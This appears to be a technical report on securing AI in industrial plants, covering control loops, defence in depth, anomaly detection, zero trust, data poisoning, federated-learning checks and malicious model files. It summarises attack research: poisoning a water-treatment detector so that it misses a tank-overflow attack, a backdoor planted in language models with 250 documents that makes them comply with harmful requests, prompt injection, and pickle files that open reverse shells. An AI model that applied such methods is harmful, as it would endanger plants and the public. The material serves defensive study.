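# Defence in depth, anomaly detection and zero trust for AI systems in industrial plants

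## Industrial control systems, the AI inside them, and three security principles

An industrial control system is the set of instruments, computers and networks that runs a physical process, such as a power station, a water works or a car plant. Engineers call this equipment operational technology (OT) to distinguish it from office information technology (IT). An error in OT can open the wrong valve, whereas an error in an office system damages data.

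Plant engineers have used statistical models and machine learning for many years, mostly for forecasting, optimisation and operator support. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with eight partner agencies, focuses on machine-learning models, large language models (LLMs, which generate text in response to text) and AI agents (software in which a model chooses actions and carries them out with tools). The agencies consider these harder to integrate safely into a plant than the older methods. Operators and governments are starting to protect them with principles already used to protect the plant itself: defence in depth, anomaly detection and, more recently, zero trust.

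### Sensors, controllers and the loop between them

The basic unit of control is a loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its 2023 guide to OT security. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target, called the setpoint, and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, which acts on the process. The sensor then measures the result, and the loop repeats.

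In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that repeats one short cycle: read the inputs, run the program, write the outputs. A common program is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. Write e(t) for the error at time t, meaning the setpoint minus the measurement. The command to the actuator is then

u(t) = Kp·e(t) + Ki·∫e(t)dt + Kd·de(t)/dt

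The correction depends on the current error, the accumulated error, and how fast the error is changing. An engineer chooses a constant to weight each of these three terms and, with a reasonable description of the process, can predict how the loop will respond to a disturbance.

One control loop can also calculate the setpoint of another, so that a slow supervisory loop steers a fast local one. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. Not all control uses such feedback loops. In open-loop control, the controller applies fixed settings whatever the result, and in manual mode, people do everything. NIST advises designers to allow a plant to step down from full automation to an emergency mode, in which operators do more, and then to manual operation.

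A supervisory system sits above the controllers. Assets spread over a wide area, such as pipelines and power grids, usually have a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, whose control centre polls remote sites every few seconds or minutes and sends out new setpoints. A single site such as a refinery more often has a distributed control system (DCS). Operators watch and adjust both kinds of system through screens called human-machine interfaces (HMIs). A database called the historian stores time-stamped readings, each under a tag that names one data point, such as a tank level. Engineers built historians for trend analysis and reporting, but these databases are now also the obvious source of training data.

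Hazardous processes also have a safety instrumented system (SIS), which takes no part in normal production. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and it brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. Designers traditionally kept it physically and logically separate from the control system so that a control failure could not disable it. Some newer products connect the two, which lets operators see safety information on their ordinary screens but reduces that separation.

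### Why safety and availability outrank secrecy

Office security puts the confidentiality and integrity of data first. In OT, according to NIST, safety comes first, followed by integrity and availability, with confidentiality last. This is because many processes run continuously, and a controller that restarts in the middle of one may spoil a batch, damage a machine or hurt someone. Failures can also spread, and in one NIST example, the loss of a microwave link in a power company's SCADA system could force a large generator offline, unbalance the grid and cause a blackout that stops water treatment works many kilometres away. A security measure that obstructs an operator during an emergency is also a hazard, and NIST rules out any measure that impairs safety.

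Secrecy still matters despite the ranking, because network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety documents stay useful to an attacker for years. AI adds a smaller complication, as CISA points out. Pressure and flow readings used to lose their value quickly, but a model trained on them may retain traces of them for as long as it exists.

OT equipment also stays in service much longer than IT equipment. NIST puts the life of IT components at three to five years and that of OT components at 10 to 15 years or more, and CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) describes lifecycles lasting decades. Owners keep old equipment because replacing it is expensive and risky. The vendor built it for one process, a single supplier often supports it, and any change requires testing, perhaps revalidation, and an outage scheduled days or weeks ahead. Before making a change, the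 plant goes through management of change, a formal process in which reviewers examine the engineering case, safety effects, hardware limits, production disruption and maintenance burden. Staff back up the whole system immediately before and after the change.

Plants still run devices that would be designed differently today. Most OT networks carry commands without authentication or encryption, many old devices keep few logs, and an ordinary network scan can knock some of them offline. A learned model is hard to fit into a plant that changes slowly. CISA's guidance on AI recommends that operators keep refining models with new plant data, but management of change is meant to keep alterations rare and deliberate. An operator who retrains a model each month has to decide whether each new version counts as a change to the plant.

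### What AI does at each level

Theodore Williams and colleagues at Purdue University devised a layered scheme for industrial computing in the early 1990s. Engineers still use a version of it, the Purdue model, to sort equipment and networks by their distance from the physical process. CISA and its partners use the same levels to organise examples of AI in critical infrastructure. The examples include both established and potential uses, so they show where AI can be used but not how much of it plants have installed.

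| Purdue level | Typical equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training predictive models and for spotting large deviations |
| 1, local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and holding a known safe state |
| 2, local supervision | SCADA, DCS, HMIs | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators |
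| 3, site-wide supervision | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | Predictions of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Corporate IT systems | LLMs and agents for business workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data for threats and performance |

Predictive models, which turn numbers into a forecast or a category, dominate levels 0 to 3. LLMs are found mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. This division makes technical sense because a level 1 controller has little spare memory and a strict deadline in every cycle, while developers usually build some randomness into LLMs, so the same question can produce different answers. However, the division is customary and nothing enforces it. Vendors are putting AI features into OT devices, and some of those devices need an internet connection to work, which links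 a low level of the plant to a network far outside it.

A model's level is also a poor guide to the harm it can do. A maintenance forecaster and a program that rewrites setpoints may run on the same level 3 server, but only the second has the authority to change how the plant runs.

### Advice, setpoints and closed-loop control

CISA distinguishes passive AI systems, which make recommendations, from active ones, which directly influence control. Dividing the active systems further by whether a conventional controller sits between the model and the machinery helps in judging risk.

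A model with advisory authority makes recommendations, and a person decides whether to follow them. CISA suggests passing these recommendations through the plant's existing change-management process. To illustrate monitoring, it describes a maintenance model with read-only access to plant data. In another example, a fictional company wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. The risk it records is that staff replace equipment too early, which would lose money but endanger no one. A missed failure would be worse, though the model still would not have acted on the generator.

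When a model has authority over setpoints, it writes a new target and the PLC adjusts the process to reach it. The PID loop still works as designed, and the PLC can reject a target outside a fixed range, but there is no longer a pause in which a person might notice that the target makes no sense. CISA urges caution about active systems because a problem can escalate before operators become aware of it.

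A model that rewrites setpoints in response to readings already forms a kind of slow outer loop. The term closed-loop control is best kept for the narrower case in which the model's output drives the actuator with no conventional controller in between. In that case, timing affects safety, because a late command can be as bad as a wrong one and AI systems may not meet control deadlines. CISA advises operators to limit active control without a human in the loop. Where AI updates control logic, CISA recommends using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of plant state to determine when a person should step in. The agencies also say that plants should almost certainly not use LLMs for safety decisions.

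An AI system that only advises operators can end up controlling the process without anyone changing its permissions. If an operator accepts every recommendation for six months, the model is in practice setting the process, even though the operator is still formally the decision-maker. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose manual skills and miss safety information that the AI misses.

### A drinking-water plant

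A small example makes these distinctions easier to follow. All its numbers are illustrative and come from no real plant.

A waterworks treats 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour. After filtration, a pump adds chlorine, and the water spends about half an hour in a 500 cubic metre contact tank while the chlorine kills microbes. Impurities in the water use up some of the chlorine, a loss engineers call the chlorine demand. The chlorine left at the outlet, called the residual, protects the water in the pipes. With a dose of 2.0 milligrams per litre and a demand of 1.2, the residual is 0.8, which is the plant's target. Too little chlorine leaves pathogens alive, and too much makes the water unpleasant and, at higher doses, harmful.

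A machine-learning model on a level 3 server proposes a chlorine dose from three tags it receives every minute: the flow, the turbidity (cloudiness, which tends to go with a higher chlorine demand) and the residual at the outlet. Its developers trained it on two years of minute-by-minute historian records, about a million rows, in which experienced operators had chosen the dose. In the first year the proposal appears on the HMI and an operator enters or ignores it. In the second year the model writes the dose setpoint itself, and the PLC multiplies dose by flow to get the pump rate, here 2 kilograms of chlorine an hour. The PLC rejects any dose below 1.0 or above 3.5 milligrams per litre. A separate safety system stops the pump and closes the plant's outlet valve if the residual rises above 4.0 or falls below 0.2.

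Two features of this plant make the model hard to supervise. First, the model makes 1,440 proposals a day, far more than a person can weigh individually, so even in the advisory year the operator is likely to only glance at each one. Second, because of the delay in the tank, the model issues about thirty more proposals before the outlet sensor registers the effect of one dose.

The fixed range on the dose gives only limited protection, because whether a dose is safe depends on the water. The PLC would accept a dose of 1.0, but water with a demand of 1.2 would use up all of it and leave no residual. The plant relies on the model to estimate that demand from the readings.

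### The three principles

Defence in depth means arranging several protective layers so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. The phrase comes from military planning, where successive lines slow an attacker who has broken through the front. Nuclear engineers adopted it for reactor safety before computer-security specialists did. NIST applies it to OT through measures such as staff training, firewalls between office and plant networks, spare components, locked doors and tested patches. At the water works, the layers include the permissions on the historian, the operator's review in the first year, the PLC's range check and the safety system. The layers are less effective if one cause can defeat several of them at once, as a faulty residual sensor would if it fed both the model and the safety system.

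Anomaly detection raises an alarm when measurements depart from a model of normal behaviour. Walter Shewhart gave factories a statistical version in the 1920s with his control charts, and Dorothy Denning brought the idea to computer security in a 1987 paper on intrusion detection. CISA describes two approaches for OT. Baseline-based detection learns normal behaviour from past data. It works well in plants because their behaviour changes little, provided the learning period covers every mode of operation. Specification-based detection starts from a definition of valid behaviour, much as a simple safety system does, and raises an alarm at anything outside it.

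The simplest baseline rule flags a reading x when |x − μ| > 3σ, where μ is the historical mean and σ the standard deviation. If readings were independent and normally distributed, the rule would flag about 0.27 per cent of harmless ones. That is roughly four false alarms a day for one tag sampled every minute, and a plant has thousands of tags. CISA's guidance on AI also applies the method to the AI itself, using statistical process control to check a maintenance model's predictions for outliers.

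Zero trust is an architecture that checks each access request by identity, context and risk, rather than granting access because of network location. John Kindervag, then an analyst at Forrester Research, popularised the term in 2010 when he argued against networks that trusted everyone inside them. The approach assumes that an intruder is already present and tries to limit how far the intruder can move. In a plant, it can control access to individual tags. The chlorine model's account, for example, might have permission to read three tags and write one. CISA and its co-authors consider it neither reasonable nor feasible to transfer office practice wholesale to plants. Many old devices cannot check an identity, and operators need a way in during an emergency even if the access system denies them access.

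Identity checks have a further limit when the account belongs to a model. They establish only which program sent a request and whether it may send requests of that type. If someone has tampered with the chlorine model's training data, its harmful proposals will still pass these checks, because they come from the right server, under the right account, for the right tag.

### How attackers can turn a model

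NIST's taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides the standard vocabulary for such tampering. Most of its terms apply directly to the water works.

In data poisoning, an attacker alters training data so that the resulting model makes the errors the attacker wants. For example, someone with write access to the historian might lower the recorded doses for days of high turbidity. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen, such as an odd but harmless sequence of flow readings. Without the trigger, the model passes its tests. Evasion alters the model's input at run time and leaves the model unchanged, for instance with a forged turbidity value that makes dirty water look clean. In model extraction, the attacker recovers a model's design or parameters, and can then use a copy to rehearse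 the other attacks in private. In prompt injection, an application combines untrusted text with its developer's instructions in a single prompt, and a language model follows the untrusted text as if it were an instruction.

Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types the text and indirect when he plants it in something the system later retrieves, such as a contractor's manual. The chlorine model is immune because it accepts only numbers, but an LLM assistant that reads the plant's maintenance records is vulnerable.

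These attacks predate the current interest in AI. Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion of spam filters to 2004 and poisoning of a system that generated computer-worm signatures to 2006. They also list later work that poisoned detectors of abnormal network traffic. Much of the best-known research since then concerns images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly without anyone noticing. Data that must follow internal rules are harder to forge. When researchers applied image methods to network traffic, the altered records were often infeasible because they broke the format's constraints. Plant data probably give defenders a similar advantage, since a false flow reading ought to be inconsistent with the tank level and the pump speed.

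That advantage is limited because real attackers often use simple methods. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose study the taxonomy reports, examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, and none of the optimisation techniques common in the research literature. In a water works, an equivalent attack would be to freeze a sensor value at yesterday's reading.

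### What a learned model lacks

Conventional security controls assume that somebody has specified how the protected system should behave and that its flaws can be repaired. A PID loop has three constants and an equation, and a safety system has a list of limits, so an inspector can compare what each device does with what it should do. When a PLC mishandles a message, the vendor can find the faulty code and issue a patch that leaves the rest of the program unchanged.

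Nobody wrote down what the chlorine model should propose at a flow of 870, a turbidity of 0.9 and a residual of 0.6. The model learned its answer from nearby training examples. Engineers can judge that answer against their experience, but they have no specification that would show whether it is a fault. CISA notes that predictive models and LLMs are often so opaque that auditors struggle to reconstruct the reason for a decision. Developers can retrain the model to correct a bad answer, but retraining can change many parameters at once and may alter proposals that the engineers had already tested and approved.

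Defences against deliberate attack are no more reliable. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that support some modern cryptography. Developers adopt most mitigations because they appear to work, and stronger attacks have repeatedly broken them; one group circumvented 13 published defences against evasion. Adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled attack examples to the training data, is among the more durable methods, but it usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs.

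Plants also contain many conventional controllers that no vendor will ever patch. Operators keep them in service by restricting what can reach them and limiting what they can do. That experience may carry over to learned models better than the habits of office IT, where the usual answer to a flaw is an update. But an unpatched controller still has a specification, so its owners know what it should do and can build barriers around it accordingly. Plants that use AI need to know which protections still work when a component has no full specification and no reliable repair.

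## Protecting the data a model learns from

Data poisoning lets an attacker change a model without touching its code. The main official advice on preventing this is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA and four other agencies. It is written partly for operators of critical infrastructure, but most of its controls come from ordinary data security. To apply them to a plant, an operator has to trace each reading from the instrument to the training run and work out who could alter it on the way.

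### From the sensor to the training set

At the water works, each reading from the outlet chlorine analyser passes through the PLC and the supervisory system to the historian. A scheduled job then copies the records to a server outside the control network, where a data engineer fills gaps, deletes readings taken during maintenance and saves the training set.

| Step | Who could alter the data | Main controls |
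|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Maintenance staff; anyone who can reach the probe or its cable | Locks, calibration records, a second instrument |
| PLC and plant network | Anyone with a foothold on a network that lacks authentication | Network separation, restricted engineering access |
| Historian | Administrators, engineers, vendors with remote accounts | Separate read and write permissions, logs of every change |
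| Export | Whoever runs the transfer server | One-way transfer, a hash at each end |
| Preparation | Data engineers and contractors | Signed revisions, a provenance record |
| Training set | Anyone with write access to the store | A hash check before each run, outlier screening, held-out reference data |

Access control reduces the number of people who could damage the data at each step. CISA advises operators to find out where their training data is stored, who can view or modify it, and how AI vendors use it, especially from the cloud or from abroad. It also encourages plants to push data out to AI systems so that those systems need no permanent connection into the control network. At the historian, the collection service needs write access, while the model's developers need only read access. An engineer who applies the wrong unit conversion can spoil a model as thoroughly as an intruder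 can, which is a reason to restrict trusted staff as well.

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Changing one digit of the file produces a different code, so the water works can compute the hash when the records leave the historian and compare it with one computed just before training. An intruder who can replace both the file and the recorded hash would pass this check. A digital signature protects against this. The sender signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it. The NSA recommends signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign the revision.

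A provenance record lists where data came from and what happened to it. The NSA guidance calls for a signed, append-only ledger, in which people can add entries but not change old ones. When the data engineer fills a gap in the residual readings, the ledger gains a new entry and keeps the old one. Software should verify the database's certificate before every training run, and if the check fails, staff should stop training and audit the database. The ledger is also useful after an incident. If the water works discovers in June that the February readings were false, it can find out which versions of the model were trained on them.

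Outlier screening checks the data values themselves. The NSA recommends running anomaly detection before training, removing suspicious points, and repeating this each time the model's parameters are about to change. Developers use held-out reference data only to test the trained model. The NSA asks for training and evaluation sets that do not overlap, mainly so that developers can measure performance properly. To protect against tampering, the reference set also needs its own permissions, because an intruder who can edit both sets can make a bad model pass its test.

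### What a signature proves

A valid signature on a historian record proves that nobody has changed the record since the historian signed it, but not that the recorded value was correct. If deposits have fouled the chlorine probe, or someone has tampered with its cable, the historian signs a false value and every later check succeeds. The NSA guidance describes a similar limit for content credentials (signed notes on a file's origin and edits), which do not on their own let a reader determine whether the content is true.

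Hashes and signatures protect conventional software more easily than sensor data. Engineers can compare the hash of a PLC program, or of a finished model's files, with that of a version someone has reviewed and approved. A sensor reading has no approved version and can only be checked against the water itself. Signing readings closer to the instrument would shorten the stretch where they are unprotected, but many field devices cannot compute a signature, and even one that could would sign whatever a misplaced probe measured. Integrity controls therefore protect plant data about as well as any other data once it is in the historian, but do little before that. Evidence that a reading is true has to come from another measurement, such as a second analyser's reading or a water sample that staff test by hand, or from a physical relation between several readings.

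### How poisoning builds up through retraining

The gap matters most for models that keep learning from the plant. A detector's baseline goes out of date as pumps wear, seasons change and operators adopt new settings, so engineers retrain the detector on recent data. They commonly leave out any period in which it raised an alarm, which means the current detector's alarms determine which data the next one is trained on. An attacker who keeps false readings just inside the limits gets them into the training data. Retraining then shifts the limits slightly towards those readings, and the next false readings can go slightly further.

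Small changes to data can add up to a large error without triggering an anomaly check. In a hypothetical plant, a sensor reports how full a storage tank is, from 0 to 100 per cent, and no controller acts on the reading. The tank's true average is 50 per cent every week. Someone raises the readings by a further 0.5 percentage points each week, and a weekly check flags any average that differs from the previous week's by more than 2 points. The difference is always 0.5 points, so all 52 checks pass. After a year the shift is 52 × 0.5 = 26 points, and the average reading is 76 per cent.

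Retraining does not help. Suppose engineers retrain a detector each week on the previous four weeks of data. In week n the false shift is 0.5n points, while the average shift in the training data is 0.5(n − 2.5) points. The difference stays at 1.25 points however long the manipulation lasts. The difference from a fixed reference taken on the day the tank entered service is 0.5n points, so a limit of 5 points would catch the manipulation in week 11.

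A fixed reference also sets off alarms for legitimate changes, and somebody has to investigate each alarm. The plant will need to renew the reference from time to time. Renewing it from the sensor's own recent readings would restore the original weakness, so staff should first measure the tank another way.

The speed of a change is a poor way to tell drift from poisoning in a plant. The NSA suggests that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. That may be right on average, but a patient attacker will choose to be slow, and readings can also change a lot without an attack. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) examined records from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant that researchers in Singapore built for security tests. Between the plant's week of normal operation and the later days of staged attacks,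 spent reagents and dirty probes caused the chemical analysers to drift by up to 18 times their normal standard deviation. Dropping these instruments made the paper's detector more accurate. Dropping the analyser would not work for the chlorine model, because it supplies one of the model's three inputs.

### Poisoning a detector on water-treatment data

In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) tested such attacks on SWaT data and described this as the first demonstration of its kind. Their detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings and tries to reconstruct them. The detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction is too far from the original.

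The attacker in the study controls one sensor. The PLC and the detector receive the same false values, which makes his task harder than in some earlier work, where attackers could send each a different version. The other assumptions favour him, because he knows the detector's parameters and retraining schedule. He supplies false training data so that the detector will miss a later attack, such as a false low level reading that causes a tank to overflow. This data must not raise alarms, and the retrained detector must still accept ordinary readings, since a burst of false alarms would expose him.

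The SWaT records cover 51 sensors and actuators over seven days of normal operation and four days that contain 36 attacks. Kravchik and colleagues chose seven attacks that falsify a tank level. They had no access to the plant and did not have the true levels during the attacks, so they recreated each attack by applying the same change to normal data. They then tried generating poisoned data in two ways, by simple interpolation between normal readings and the target, and by a more elaborate method that uses the gradients of the training process. The detector's window, the number of consecutive readings it examines together, clearly affected the results.

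| Readings in the window | Attacks hidden by interpolation | Attacks hidden by the gradient method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

The simpler method did at least as well throughout. It needed between 1 and 39 poisoned samples, each a stretch of false signal rather than a single reading. Longer windows usually forced the attacker to supply more samples, and they reduced the detector's ordinary accuracy only slightly. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.846 with a window of one reading to between 0.824 and 0.831 with longer windows.

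A lower alarm threshold also helped. Kravchik and colleagues could set it at a quarter of their usual value without causing false alarms on the SWaT data. They also ran two detectors with different windows side by side, so that an attacker had to poison both. In one test on artificial signals, the attacker needed 8 poisoned samples against one detector, 5 against the other and 62 against the pair. They did not test the pair on plant data.

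These results show that an operator cannot rely on a detector to screen its own training data. They are weaker evidence that an attacker could succeed in a running plant. The team worked offline, tested only autoencoders, and considered their methods too slow for real-time use. In the tests on artificial signals, the attacker often had to supply more false data than the original training set contained. While the attacker was supplying it, an operator might notice something wrong, or ordinary changes in the process might undo the effect.

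### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where no operator controls the sources. The NSA guidance reports that an attacker could poison some published datasets by buying expired web domains for about $1,000, and in some cases for $60. Many researchers had nevertheless expected large models to be safer, because they assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data.

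Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but write normally otherwise. The team counted an attack as successful if perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, increased by more than 50.

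The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The same number of documents was enough even though the largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples were needed. This counts against one measure in the NSA guidance, adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data. Clean training after the poisoning was more useful, and slowly weakened a backdoor in a separate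 test.

The team used simple backdoors and did not test whether those planted during initial training would survive the safety training that developers normally carry out before release. The study also used no sensor data, so it does not show that 250 altered minutes in the historian would corrupt the chlorine model. That model is far smaller and learns from numbers rather than text, and false plant readings, unlike documents, have to agree with one another. In the SWaT experiments, the amount of poison needed depended heavily on the attack, the window and the threshold. The number of poisoned samples needed might be stable for sensor models too, but someone would have to test that.

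A plant operator whose assistant runs on an outside supplier's language model cannot inspect the original training text. The NSA recommends asking the developer to certify that the text contains no data known to be compromised, but the certificate covers only what the developer has found. If the operator fine-tunes the assistant on its own maintenance records, it can at least check who wrote each one. A rule that accepts a batch because only 0.1 per cent of it looks suspicious offers little protection, since a batch of 250,000 records could then include 250 suspicious ones.

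### Learning across several utilities

A single water company has few recorded attacks to learn from, and companies are reluctant to share plant data. Federated learning lets them train a common model without doing so. A coordinator sends the current model to each company, each company trains it on its own readings, and only the changes to the model's parameters go back. In the simplest version, the coordinator combines them as a weighted average:

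θ(new) = θ(old) + Σ wᵢ·Δᵢ

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, Δᵢ for the change that company i sends, and wᵢ for its weight. The NSA guidance lists the technique among ways to protect privacy, but that privacy weakens security. A compromised company can train on false data, and the coordinator cannot tell what the data looked like because it receives only a list of numbers.

The usual defence compares the changes that companies send and discounts those that stand out. This assumes that honest companies send similar changes. But water companies have different equipment, settings and daily cycles, so their honest changes vary widely and a malicious one can go unnoticed. Nijsse and colleagues propose also checking the training data against the laws of physics.

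In a tank with vertical sides, the level must change in line with the water going in and out:

A·ΔL/Δt = inflow − outflow

A is the tank's cross-section and ΔL is the change in level over the time Δt. If a tank with a cross-section of 100 square metres takes in 1,000 cubic metres an hour and releases 900, its level must rise by one metre an hour. A record that shows a constant level must contain an error. A second kind of rule checks that flow meters show flow when a pump is running and none when it is stopped.

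Software derives these rules from a record of attack-free operation. For each rule, Nijsse and colleagues take the error that 99.9 per cent of normal readings stay within and set the tolerance at 1.5 times that value. If more than 1 per cent of the rows in a company's training batch break any rule, the coordinator rejects the company's contribution for that round.

### Testing the physical check

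The team tested the check on SWaT, on a second physical testbed for water distribution called WADI, and on BATADAL, a simulated city network. They also compared seven ways of combining the contributions. For each physical testbed, they split one plant's record into ten consecutive slices and treated each slice as a company, with three of the ten malicious. This resembles a utility with several identical sites more than a group of different ones. For BATADAL, they created five companies, two of them malicious.

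The check rejected none of the 25 honest datasets across the three sources. The margin was not large, because 0.51 per cent of rows broke a rule in the worst honest dataset and a limit of 0.5 per cent would have excluded it. On SWaT and BATADAL, the check caught every fabrication that broke the relation between instruments. On WADI, where water leaves through unmetered connections and no tank rule was reliable, up to 23.5 per cent of batches with one kind of fabrication passed the check.

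Replayed recordings of real attacks were harder to catch, because many attacks break no rule that the check can test with the plant's meters. With five rules, the check recognised 12 of SWaT's 35 recorded attacks. It missed a ten-hour attack that drained water between stages, so the team loosened the criteria for accepting a rule. This produced nine rules, which recognised 20 attacks. Because the team made this change after seeing the miss, the second figure probably overstates the method's performance somewhat. On WADI, seven rules recognised 3 of 14 attacks.

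The team then assumed an attacker who knows the rules and adjusts the false data to fit them. They measured the damage by recall, the share of the targeted attack time that the shared detector flags. Across five ways of combining contributions, the nine-rule check recovered 78 per cent of the recall lost to poisoning (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 97). Much of that recovery came from forcing the attacker's data to obey the rules, which alone removed 55 per cent of the damage. With only five rules, rejecting batches added no significant further benefit.

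The percentages obscure how weak the detector was, even without poisoning. With simple averaging and only honest companies taking part, it flagged 19.8 per cent of the targeted attack time. Poisoning reduced this to 13.3 per cent, and the check brought it back to 18.6 per cent. The overall F1 score stayed at about 0.77 throughout, so an operator who watched only that score would have missed the poisoning. A held-out reference set should therefore include the attacks that the plant most needs to catch, with a separate result for each.

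Reference data also improved the comparison of parameter changes. FLTrust, the most effective method against false data, scores each company's parameter change against one that the coordinator computes from its own clean data. It limited the loss of recall to between 1.4 and 2.0 points. The physical check cannot replace such methods, because it accepted every company that trained on honest data and then tampered with the result.

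Sending raw readings to the coordinator for checking would defeat the purpose of federated learning. Nijsse and colleagues therefore built a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method by which a company can show that its data meets the rules without revealing the data. The company commits to a batch of 1,024 rows, a random challenge selects 32 of them, and the company proves that at most one of the 32 breaks a rule. Producing the proof took 12 seconds on an ordinary workstation. However, the proof does not cover the training, so a company could submit a proof for data that meets the rules and train on something else. Proving the training itself still takes too much computation.

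Physical checks and signatures cover some of each other's gaps. Genuine readings that someone has cut up and rearranged fit the physical rules almost everywhere, but signed timestamps would expose them. A false reading with a valid signature may still conflict with a flow meter. Neither control catches a false reading that no other instrument can contradict. The method found little to check on a testbed with boilers and turbines, and it accepted every batch there. The chlorine residual at the water works has the same problem, since flow meters and tank levels don't show how much chlorine the water has used up. For that tag, the operator needs a second analyser or a regular manual test.

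## Verifying model files, suppliers and updates

Sound training data does not protect a plant if someone alters the finished model. A model reaches the plant as a set of files, usually through several companies, any of which can change it by mistake or let an intruder change it.

### From a public repository to a pump

Suppose the water works buys a device that measures pump vibration and warns of worn bearings. A research group trained the original model on recordings of many machines and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. An integrator, a company that assembles systems for plants, downloaded the model, fine-tuned it on pump recordings and compressed it to fit the device's small processor. The device maker built this version into its firmware and now sends updates over the internet.

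Fine-tuning and compression change the model's weights, so the file on the pump has a different hash from the file on Hugging Face, and no single check can cover every step between them. Each company has to verify what it receives and vouch for what it passes on. The water works sees only the last of these handovers. CISA advises owners to agree these responsibilities explicitly with the AI manufacturer, the OT supplier and the integrator.

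Developers rarely seem to make such checks. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of them, or 22.1 per cent, in more than 5,000 projects. When they analysed how Python programs use these models, none of the recurring patterns they found included a check on where the model came from. The flagged models may not all be malicious, and a program may name a model without anyone running it. The study covered open-source projects rather than plants, though integrators often build on the same public models and tools.

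### Files that run code when opened

Opening a model file can be dangerous, even though a trained model is mostly a long list of numbers. Many developers save models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects, and a pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding the object. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers exploit this. One instruction imports a Python function by name and another calls it. A genuine model file might call a function that loads the weights, while a malicious one can call a function that runs any command on the computer. The command runs as soon as an engineer loads the file, before anyone has tested the model.

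The safetensors format removes this risk by storing only the numbers and a short description of how to arrange them. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside audit found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, but adds that no audit can prove the absence of flaws. Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9 per cent of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month.

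People who still need pickle files have two main protections, scanners and restricted loaders. Scanners check files against a list of dangerous functions, so they miss any dangerous function that isn't listed. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners, one of them by calling forbidden functions indirectly. Restricted loaders are safer because they allow only functions on an approved list, but they also block some models. The loader in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, could not open at least one model in 15.4 per cent of the popular pickle-only repositories the team sampled. Some software that depends on such models switches the restriction off.

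PickleBall, the team's own tool, analyses each library's source code to draw up a separate approved list for it. In tests it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 of 252 harmless ones. Refusing one harmless model in five would be inconvenient in a research laboratory. A plant loads few models, so it can be stricter, accepting only safetensors or a similar format and requiring the supplier to do the conversion.

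In March 2026, the pseudonymous researcher halaali198 reported in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* that a Hugging Face repository presented as a language model held only a 10-kilobyte pickle file. Loading the file opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can run commands on the victim's machine. People had downloaded the file 108 times in three days, and none of the site's scanners had flagged it.

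In the second case, the malware was in a script beside the model, so replacing pickle with a safe file format would not have helped. On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer (2026), in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, reported a malicious copy of a genuine release by the AI developer OpenAI. The copy's description told users to run a loader script. A function in the script, named as if it verified a checksum, switched off a security check and fetched a program that stole passwords and other credentials from Windows computers. The program also looked for saved remote-access settings, which on a plant engineer's laptop could include those for the control network. The repository reached the top of the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads, though HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated that number.

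### Signing a model

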